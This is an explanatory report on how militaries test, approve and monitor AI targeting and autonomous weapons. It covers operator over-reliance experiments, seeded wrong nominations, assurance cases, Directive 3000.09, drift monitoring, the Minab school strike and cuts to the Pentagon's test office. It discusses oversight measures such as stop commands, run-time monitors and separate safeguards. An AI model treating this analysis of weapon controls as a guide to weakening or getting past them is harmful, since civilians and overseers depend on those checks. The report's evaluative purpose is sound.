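The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires a strategy for evaluating people and machines as a team. The department's autonomy guidebook says the military's measures for this are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it doesn't cover a program that only nominates targets.

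### What the trial measures

The manual tells testers to find out whether users can predict the system's behaviour, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A trial of a drone that nominates targets could measure four things.

| What testers want to know | What they do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Whether operators can predict the drone | Pause a simulated run and ask what it will do next | Share of correct predictions |
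| Whether they notice that it has left its known conditions | Thicken the haze beyond the tested limit | Time until they stop relying on it, and false alarms in normal haze |
| Whether they reject wrong targets | Mix wrong nominations with correct ones | Rejection rates for both kinds |
| Whether they can stop it in time | Make it turn towards a bus after the operator has approved a launcher | Share of stop commands that take effect before release |

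If the drone attacks in 80% of the scenes, an operator who always predicts an attack will be right 80% of the time. Testers should therefore include enough scenes in which the drone holds fire and score those separately.

Operators can notice a problem only if the display shows it, and the XQ-58A's remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was flying. Operators also need enough time to stop a weapon. In the invented run where the drone mistook a bus for a launcher, it selected the bus 1.7 seconds before release. If a stop command takes half a second to reach the drone, the operator has 1.2 seconds to notice, decide and press the button. Testers should count how many stop commands arrive in time, because an average reaction time would not show how many were late. They should run this test with ordinary operators, since safety pilots have practised taking over.

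### How much approval reduces the error rate

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong. If operators reject 60% of the wrong targets and 5% of the correct ones, they approve 40 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, so 4.5% of the approved targets are wrong.

Now suppose that time pressure halves the rejection of wrong nominations to 30%, while operators still reject 5% of the correct ones.

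| Operators | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With enough time | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Under time pressure | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Approving everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Under time pressure, the operators reduce the original error rate by only about a quarter, and they still turn down 45 valid targets. The number of mistakes can grow faster than the error rate. If the team is hurried because it now handles 2,000 nominations in a shift instead of 1,000, it approves 140 wrong targets instead of 40.

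To bring the share of wrong targets down to 1%, operators would have to reject about 91% of the wrong nominations. Improving the recogniser would probably be easier. If only 2% of its nominations were wrong and operators still rejected 60% of those, the share would fall to about 0.9%. But operators may check less carefully when errors are rare, so testers would have to measure the rejection rate again.

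### Seeding wrong nominations

To measure these rates, testers insert wrong nominations into the normal flow, a method called seeding. A seeded nomination has to look like any other, with a believable score and label. The recogniser's own mistakes on recorded data are a good source, because operators will face similar ones in service. An absurd nomination, such as a lake labelled as a tank, would make the operators look better than they are.

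Operators should agree beforehand to take part in a trial that may include errors, but nobody should tell them how many to expect or when. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) did something similar with simulated medical emergencies. Its system gave correct recommendations 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it could occasionally make mistakes.

A general warning like this may not change the results much. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. When the AI gave wrong advice, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had not. People without AI made errors on 4% of the same kind of image.

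The workload should also be realistic, with the usual number of screens, radio calls and other duties, and some seeded errors should come late in a long shift. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, matched the performance of an earlier targeting cell of more than 2,000. Evaluators would learn little about the work of those 20 people by giving each of them one nomination at a time in a quiet room.

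The hardest choice is how often to plant errors in the trial. According to a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more mistakes of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the real system is wrong once in 100 nominations and the trial system once in ten, operators may be more alert in the trial than in service. But at the realistic rate, 1,000 nominations include only ten errors. If operators reject six of those, their true rejection rate could be between about 26% and 88%. If they reject 60 of the 100 errors at the higher rate, the range is about 50% to 70%.

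Testers can keep the errors rare by using more operators and longer trials. One operator's decisions tend to be correlated, like runs on the same day. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred errors split equally among ten operators give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

Testers also need to record whether the operator could have detected each error from the information available. If an image is so blurred that nobody could tell a bus from a launcher, the operator needs a better image or a rule to hold fire, because more training won't help. Seeded nominations should never reach a live weapon, so these trials need simulated releases or an interlock that the operator can't override. Testers should wait until the trial is over to tell operators which nominations were seeded, because feedback would change how carefully operators check the rest.

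### Experiments on over-reliance

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

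In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap, but they didn't test its effect, and the three years between the surveys make the comparison less certain.

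The experiment probably understates how often wrong advice would lead to a wrong approval, because it counts only people who changed their answer and leaves out those who were already wrong and whom the AI encouraged. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but its counts suggest that this figure includes people who were already right and so had nothing to change.

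Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. A favourable test report could therefore make operators more willing to accept a weapon's nominations. Operators in a trial should get the same description of the system as they would in service.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people watched a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to recall which symbol had marked one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after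 the robot disagreed, which is close to chance.

The researchers deliberately made the task ambiguous, and they say it doesn't model real targeting procedures. Participants couldn't look at the marked image again, whereas an operator might be able to zoom in or ask for another view. The result is most relevant to operators who have to approve a target from a brief glimpse.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 people a security task in which they decided, with advice from an AI, whether pairs of photographs showed the same face. The AI was right about 93% of the time, and its advice improved performance overall. But when the researchers described the AI as 95% accurate, the odds of a correct answer were 86% lower with wrong advice than with right advice. For a typical participant and pair of faces, the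 chance of a correct answer fell from about 95% to 73%. Some of this fall may have occurred because the wrong advice consisted of the AI's real mistakes, and those pairs may have been harder for people too.

Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people made more errors when given wrong advice after a round of entirely correct advice. A short trial that begins with several wrong nominations could therefore miss a problem that develops after a week of correct ones.

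The display can make the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took more effort. If an operator can approve a target with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, testers should try a version in which both take the same effort.

Human advice can have a similar influence. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes weren't necessarily mistakes. But they suggest that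 a second person who knows the first has approved may not provide an independent check.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Testers often ask operators how much they trust a system. A high score could mean that operators know when the system works, or that they approve whatever it nominates. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* proposes a better criterion, which is whether people rely on advice more when it is good than when it is bad. Operators who approve 95% of correct nominations and 40% of wrong ones are making some distinction between them, while operators who approve 95% of both are making none, even if the two groups give the same answers on a questionnaire.

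In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets and the public had almost the same average trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. The researchers found no clear relationship between people's attitudes to AI and their errors. Holbrook and colleagues, however, found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions. Questionnaires can therefore help explain why operators accept wrong nominations, but testers still have to count how many they accept.

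### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the armed forces or a company that makes targeting software. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. As the title indicates, they were also concerned that people can't check targets as fast as the software produces them.

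The hearing followed a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of an American air campaign. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The US military was using Maven in the campaign, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said people made the final decisions about what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't show that AI chose the school by itself.

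Much of the rest comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they also said the order for a massive opening attack left less time to check targets, and that some staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one.

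AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A UN fact-finding mission later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, but its report is neither binding nor a court judgment. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about possible errors in AI-assisted operations a week after the hearing.

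If the officials' account is right, an operator who checked the school only against the main database would have found it listed as a military site and approved the strike. Testers should put outdated records in some target nominations, such as a barracks that has become a clinic, and see whether operators look for recent images and have time to study them. They should also ask operators which checks the software makes, because an operator who wrongly believes that it checks for old data has little reason to check for it themselves.

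## Deciding whether to field the system and when to test again

After the trials, someone has to decide whether soldiers may use the weapon. The programme has scores from recorded images, simulated runs, live flights and operator trials, each covering slightly different conditions. An assurance case combines these scores in a written argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence.

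### An assurance case for one use

Suppose an army wants a drone to find and attack missile launchers without an operator choosing each target. The drone would be used only over open desert that civilians have left, in daylight and dry weather, on flights of at most 30 minutes. The commander will accept a wrong engagement on no more than 1% of flights. A short version of the case might look like this.

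| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone rarely attacks a non-target | No wrong engagements in 300 independent flights | All the flights were by day, and none in rain | Daylight and dry weather only |
| It responds to the launcher, not the surroundings | Swapping launchers and trucks in paired trials never misled it | All the trials were on sand or gravel | Open desert only |
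| It stays inside its area | The run-time monitor turned it back in 60 attempts out of 60 | The monitor could still fail up to 4.9% of the time, and nobody tested it with false position data | A 10-kilometre strip without civilians around the area |
| An operator can call off an attack | 47 of 50 stop commands took effect before release | Ridges can block the radio link | The drone breaks off if it loses the link |
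| The drone in service is the one the army tested | The software matches the tested copy exactly | There is no evidence about later versions | Approval for this version only |

Each restriction responds to a gap in the evidence, and a reviewer should ask whether it closes that gap. The third doesn't, because a false satellite position could take the drone far beyond a 10-kilometre strip. The reviewer should send that claim back until the drone has a second way of checking its position. The fourth has a drawback, because an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack.

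The 1% limit applies to each flight, and an army will make many flights. At that rate, 200 flights would produce two wrong engagements on average, and 20 flights would produce 0.2. The approval could therefore allow 20 flights and then require a review.

Statistics can't determine whether 1% is acceptable. That depends on what the drone might hit by mistake and on what the army would use instead, since artillery fired at the same launcher might endanger more people.

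A serious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the opposing case, listing the ways each claim could be false.

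### Approving some uses and refusing others

Officials can decide separately for each set of conditions in which the drone might be used. They could approve it for the desert, refuse it for towns and postpone a decision on night flights until testers have flown more of them.

Restrictions that are only written down are easy to break. A unit under attack at dusk will be tempted to launch a drone that its manual limits to daylight. Engineers can build some restrictions into the weapon, such as by preventing it from arming after sunset or outside a stored geographic boundary. Testers then have to check these built-in restrictions like any other safeguard. If a commander can override one, the log should record who did so and why.

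The Pentagon has adopted limited approval for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. They must also reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. A service may repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use only if a material change creates new risk.

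Reusing test results makes sense for a radio or a gun mount, but for a learned component a new location can be a material change even if the threat is the same. A recogniser that worked at a desert base may have to handle flocks of geese and low-flying airliners at a coastal one. The rule will save work without losing much if officials treat a system's surroundings as part of its use.

Time limits help only if something has to happen before they run out. A six-month interim approval, for example, should list the tests that are due by the end of that period. Otherwise the easiest course will be to renew it.

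### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

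| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual displays and training |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design limits their likelihood and effects | Developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
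| Monitoring | Not yet required | A system is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The standard of testing must suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but the directive sets no error rate or number of trials, so the reviewers decide whether 300 flights are enough or the weapon needs 3,000. The directive calls for an acceptable level of risk that still allows the weapon to do its job, not the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking.

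Several kinds of weapon don't need senior approval. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, and another is supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption depends on how the weapon is used. A supervised gun could shoot down missiles aimed at a ship without senior approval, but it would need that approval before it selected vehicles on shore as targets.

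The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the two approvals when the military need is urgent. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules, which also apply to the exempt weapons.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. After the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then head of the office that handles the requests, said "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems", as DefenseScoop (2023) reported.

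### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have been made public by early December. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest one available to outsiders.

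The order calls for rigorous testing but also for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and people disagree about which aim will prevail. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such an accident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. This matters to testers because an enemy may interfere with a weapon to make it hit the wrong target, not just to make it miss.

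Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. These disclosures would be valuable because lawmakers could then compare the tests with what happened in service.

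*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should also cover software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. In its view, people still read the directive as a rule about the drone or missile, even when a program elsewhere decides to attack. Testers have good reason to agree, because a mistake by one drone's recogniser sends one drone to attack the wrong vehicle, while a mistake by the software that assigns targets could send 50.

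### Kinds of AI that the testing manual leaves out

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department planned to add them once test procedures had matured.

Directive 3000.09 still requires these weapons to be tested, whatever kind of AI they use. But testers have no detailed official procedure for agents like those that flew the X-62A, or for language models like Scout AI's, which turns a spoken order into a plan of attack. This gap matters more in 2026 than when the manual came out, because companies are already demonstrating such systems with explosives.

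The June order also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House will review the methods before any publication, so some may stay secret.

Until there is an agreed procedure, it seems safest to approve these systems only where a separate safeguard would prevent unacceptable harm whatever the system commands. The XQ-58A team took this approach, assuming that the agent could do anything. For instance, a learned policy could dodge missiles inside a monitored block of airspace while simpler, better-tested software controlled the release of weapons.

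### British policy, legal reviews and the UN talks

British defence has long used assurance cases. Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, adds rules for all AI, not just AI in weapons. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its AI, and projects must assess their ethical risks. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers.

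The American directive selects weapons for senior review by what they do, while the British policy sorts projects by risk. A British program that only recommends targets could therefore need high-level approval, but an American weapon avoids the senior review if an operator chooses its targets. Neither policy sets a general limit on errors.

Many countries also have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but US policy requires legal reviews, including the two in Directive 3000.09.

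That wording suits limited approval. Lawyers could find the imaginary drone lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a market town, but only if testers had measured how well it distinguishes launchers from other vehicles in each place. The article doesn't specify a method, and states don't have to publish their findings. In its guide to such reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons too. New parameters for a learned component could count as a modification.

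In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth asks lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the required information. That may be plenty of time for a net launcher. For a weapon with a learned component, the quality of the review will depend on whether the required information includes test results from crowded scenes or only marketing material and an average accuracy.

The UN talks take place under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019, its members endorsed non-binding guiding principles under which risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, testing and deployment of weapons that use emerging technologies. The definition that the group of experts agreed in 2026 helps settle which weapons the talks concern, but it doesn't specify how many trials a government should run, and each state still sets its own standard.

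### What calls for another test

An approval is based on evidence about one version of a weapon in one set of conditions. When the version or the conditions change, testers have to work out how much of that evidence still applies.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Tests to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results for the airframe, radio link and run-time monitor | Recorded images, the hardest simulated scenes and some live flights |
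| New camera | Results for the monitor and flight controls, if weight and balance are unchanged | Recognition with images from the new camera |
| New target type | Hardware results | The new target, and non-targets that resemble it |
| New region | Hardware results, apart from the effects of climate | Local terrain, traffic and civilian vehicles |
| New enemy tactic | Results against enemies who don't use it | Trials with the new decoy, camouflage or jamming |

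The changes often happen together. A new type of target usually requires retraining, so testers also have to check that the drone still recognises the old types.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs new senior approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If a developer retrains a model every month, each update may look minor, but the twelfth version could behave very differently from the one officials approved. Reviewers should compare each version with the approved one, not only with the previous month's.

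Testers also need to know when a system has changed. The June 2026 order says no company should be able to materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order presents this as protection against interference, but it would also stop a supplier from quietly replacing a tested model with an untested one.

Repeating every test after every update would be impractical, so a programme can test in stages, starting with recorded images, then using simulation and a few live flights in the scenes the update affects most. Troops can keep using the approved version until the new one has passed.

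### Regression tests and small updates

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything got worse. For a recogniser, the test scenes should include every scene that has caused a wrong engagement, many with civilian or friendly vehicles, and a random sample of ordinary scenes. Manual 5000.101 calls for testers to automate such tests as far as possible.

The rules for passing should differ between test scenes. A small fall in accuracy on ordinary scenes might be acceptable if the update fixes something important. But if the updated system attacks an ambulance in a scene where the previous version did not, that should stop the update, however much the average has improved.

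Even a small update to a recogniser can affect its results on unrelated scenes, because it uses the same parameters to identify many kinds of object. Training it on 200 pictures of a newly camouflaged launcher can change its scores for buses, even if none of those pictures contains a bus.

A small shift in the scores can invalidate earlier test results. Suppose the drone attacks only objects that score above 0.90. In a test with 10,000 non-targets, 20 score above 0.90 and another 60 score between 0.87 and 0.90. An update then raises every score by 0.03. The model still ranks the objects in the same order, so a test of how well it ranks launchers above buses would show no change. But 80 non-targets now score above 0.90, so the false alarm rate has quadrupled from 0.2% to 0.8%.

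Raising the threshold by the same amount fixes the problem here. A real update would raise some scores and lower others, so testers would have to measure the new error rate without pooling in the old results.

Regression tests also become less informative as developers train on the scenes the model failed, so testers should keep part of the test set hidden from developers and replace some scenes regularly.

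### Monitoring for drift

Even when a model is frozen, the data it receives in service changes. Snow falls, the camera lens gets scratched, or the enemy starts covering its launchers with civilian tarpaulins. Engineers call a gradual change in the data "drift", and Manual 5000.101 requires test organisations to make it possible to detect drift promptly.

One way to look for drift is to compare images from the field with those from the trials, for example in brightness or terrain. Another is to monitor the model's outputs. Suppose the drone reported an average of two launchers per flight hour in the trials, but in its first ten hours in a new region it reports 35 instead of the expected 20. If nothing had changed and the reports were independent, a count that high would occur in fewer than one in 500 ten-hour periods. There may be more launchers in the region, or the drone may be mistaking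 local trucks for launchers, so someone has to check the images.

Neither check will catch a good new decoy, because the images look normal and the confidence score is high, so the drone attacks. To find such errors, people have to work out afterwards what the drone hit, which is often difficult in a war.

Small samples limit what these checks can find. Suppose analysts verify 20 engagements a week, and the share of wrong engagements has risen from 1% to 5%. They have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week, but they would have had an 18% chance at the old rate too. Neither a single error nor a week without errors is enough to establish whether the rate has changed. Analysts need to add up the results over several weeks, which delays the warning.

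Not every programme has planned for continuous monitoring after deployment. GAO, the congressional audit office, surveyed ten officials building military AI systems, and three didn't know whether theirs would be monitored this way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, but recording equipment for monitoring is easier to build in then than to add to a finished weapon.

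### Going back to an earlier version

If an update causes problems, troops need a quick way to undo it. Manual 5000.101 calls for test organisations to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and ways to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Returning to an earlier model requires restoring everything that went with it, including the attack threshold and the software that prepares the camera images. Nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. The old version may also bring back the fault that the update was meant to fix. Crews should rehearse switching back before they need to, and testers should run a short regression test on the restored system.

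Reverting to the previous version helps only if the update caused the problem. If the enemy has found a decoy that fools the recogniser, it will probably fool the previous version too. It would then be better to switch to a safer mode, such as one in which an operator must approve each target, or to withdraw the weapon from that area until developers have retrained the recogniser. An assurance case should specify in advance who can order these measures and what evidence they need. Suspending a weapon can reasonably require much less evidence than approving it.

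### Cuts at the test office and growing budgets

The Pentagon's operational test office has lost many of the staff it needs for this work. Before the May 2025 order, it had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, a defence official told DefenseScoop. The order allowed it 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems and programmes. With 45 people, the office has roughly one person for every four systems or programmes, and some of its staff do administrative work.

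In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The services have their own test organisations, so cutting the central office doesn't end operational testing. Hegseth also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

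Critics answer that the office exists because Congress didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter that the cuts "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Nobody has yet shown that the cuts have led to deaths, and it would be hard to show because there is no record of faults that testers never looked for.

Spending on autonomous weapons has meanwhile grown quickly. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with $225 million, and that about $54 billion was requested for it for the 2027 fiscal year. The $300 million saved on testing is about half of one per cent of that request, so lack of money is a weak reason for the cuts. The argument that testing takes too long is stronger. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that even GAO has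 made 13 recommendations for updating test policy so that weapons arrive sooner.

The organisations that want the weapons may also do more of the testing. Under a September 2026 reorganisation, the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems oversees developmental testing, and a joint task force oversees operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate's defence bill would give a new command for autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the Pentagon wants its version of that command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that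 Congress may not support the plan.

Testers who work beside the users can find faults sooner and repeat a trial the next day. But a command whose mission is to build drones quickly will find it hard to report a serious fault, such as a drone that attacks buses. The command could still run most of the tests itself if an outside office kept the independent test data, chose some of the test scenes and reported the results to Congress. That would take fewer people than supervising every trial, though probably more than the test office can now spare.

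### Fielding a weapon before testing is complete

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay can also get people killed. A base without a defence against drones, for example, may lose soldiers while officials finish the paperwork. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. He went further in a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

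Combat also reveals things that tests on a range can't, such as how a determined enemy adapts. CSIS points out that Russia already uses fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. It recommends that the United States use its own exercises, where the military controls the surroundings, and systematically analyze where the software fails. It doesn't conclude that the United States should experiment in combat.

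Combat is a poor way to learn about wrong engagements because nobody has placed the vehicles and recorded what they were, as testers do on a range. Suppose a drone makes a wrong engagement on 5% of its flights, and investigators can establish what it hit in a quarter of those cases. They would identify their first wrong engagement after 80 flights on average, by which time the drone would have made about four. On a range, where the vehicles are empty, testers would identify the first after about 20 flights.

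The risk also moves to different people. Unlike test staff, soldiers may not know that the drone above them has never been tested near friendly vehicles. Civilians in a war zone haven't agreed to the risk, and they can't leave the hazard area if they don't know where it is.

The case for early fielding is therefore much stronger for some weapons than for others. An interceptor that attacks small drones over a remote base meets an urgent threat and puts few bystanders at risk, as long as friendly aircraft stay away and someone has checked where the debris will fall. An interim approval with good recording and an early review seems reasonable for that weapon. A drone that searches for vehicles near a town should pass its trials with civilian traffic before the army fields it, even if the need is urgent.
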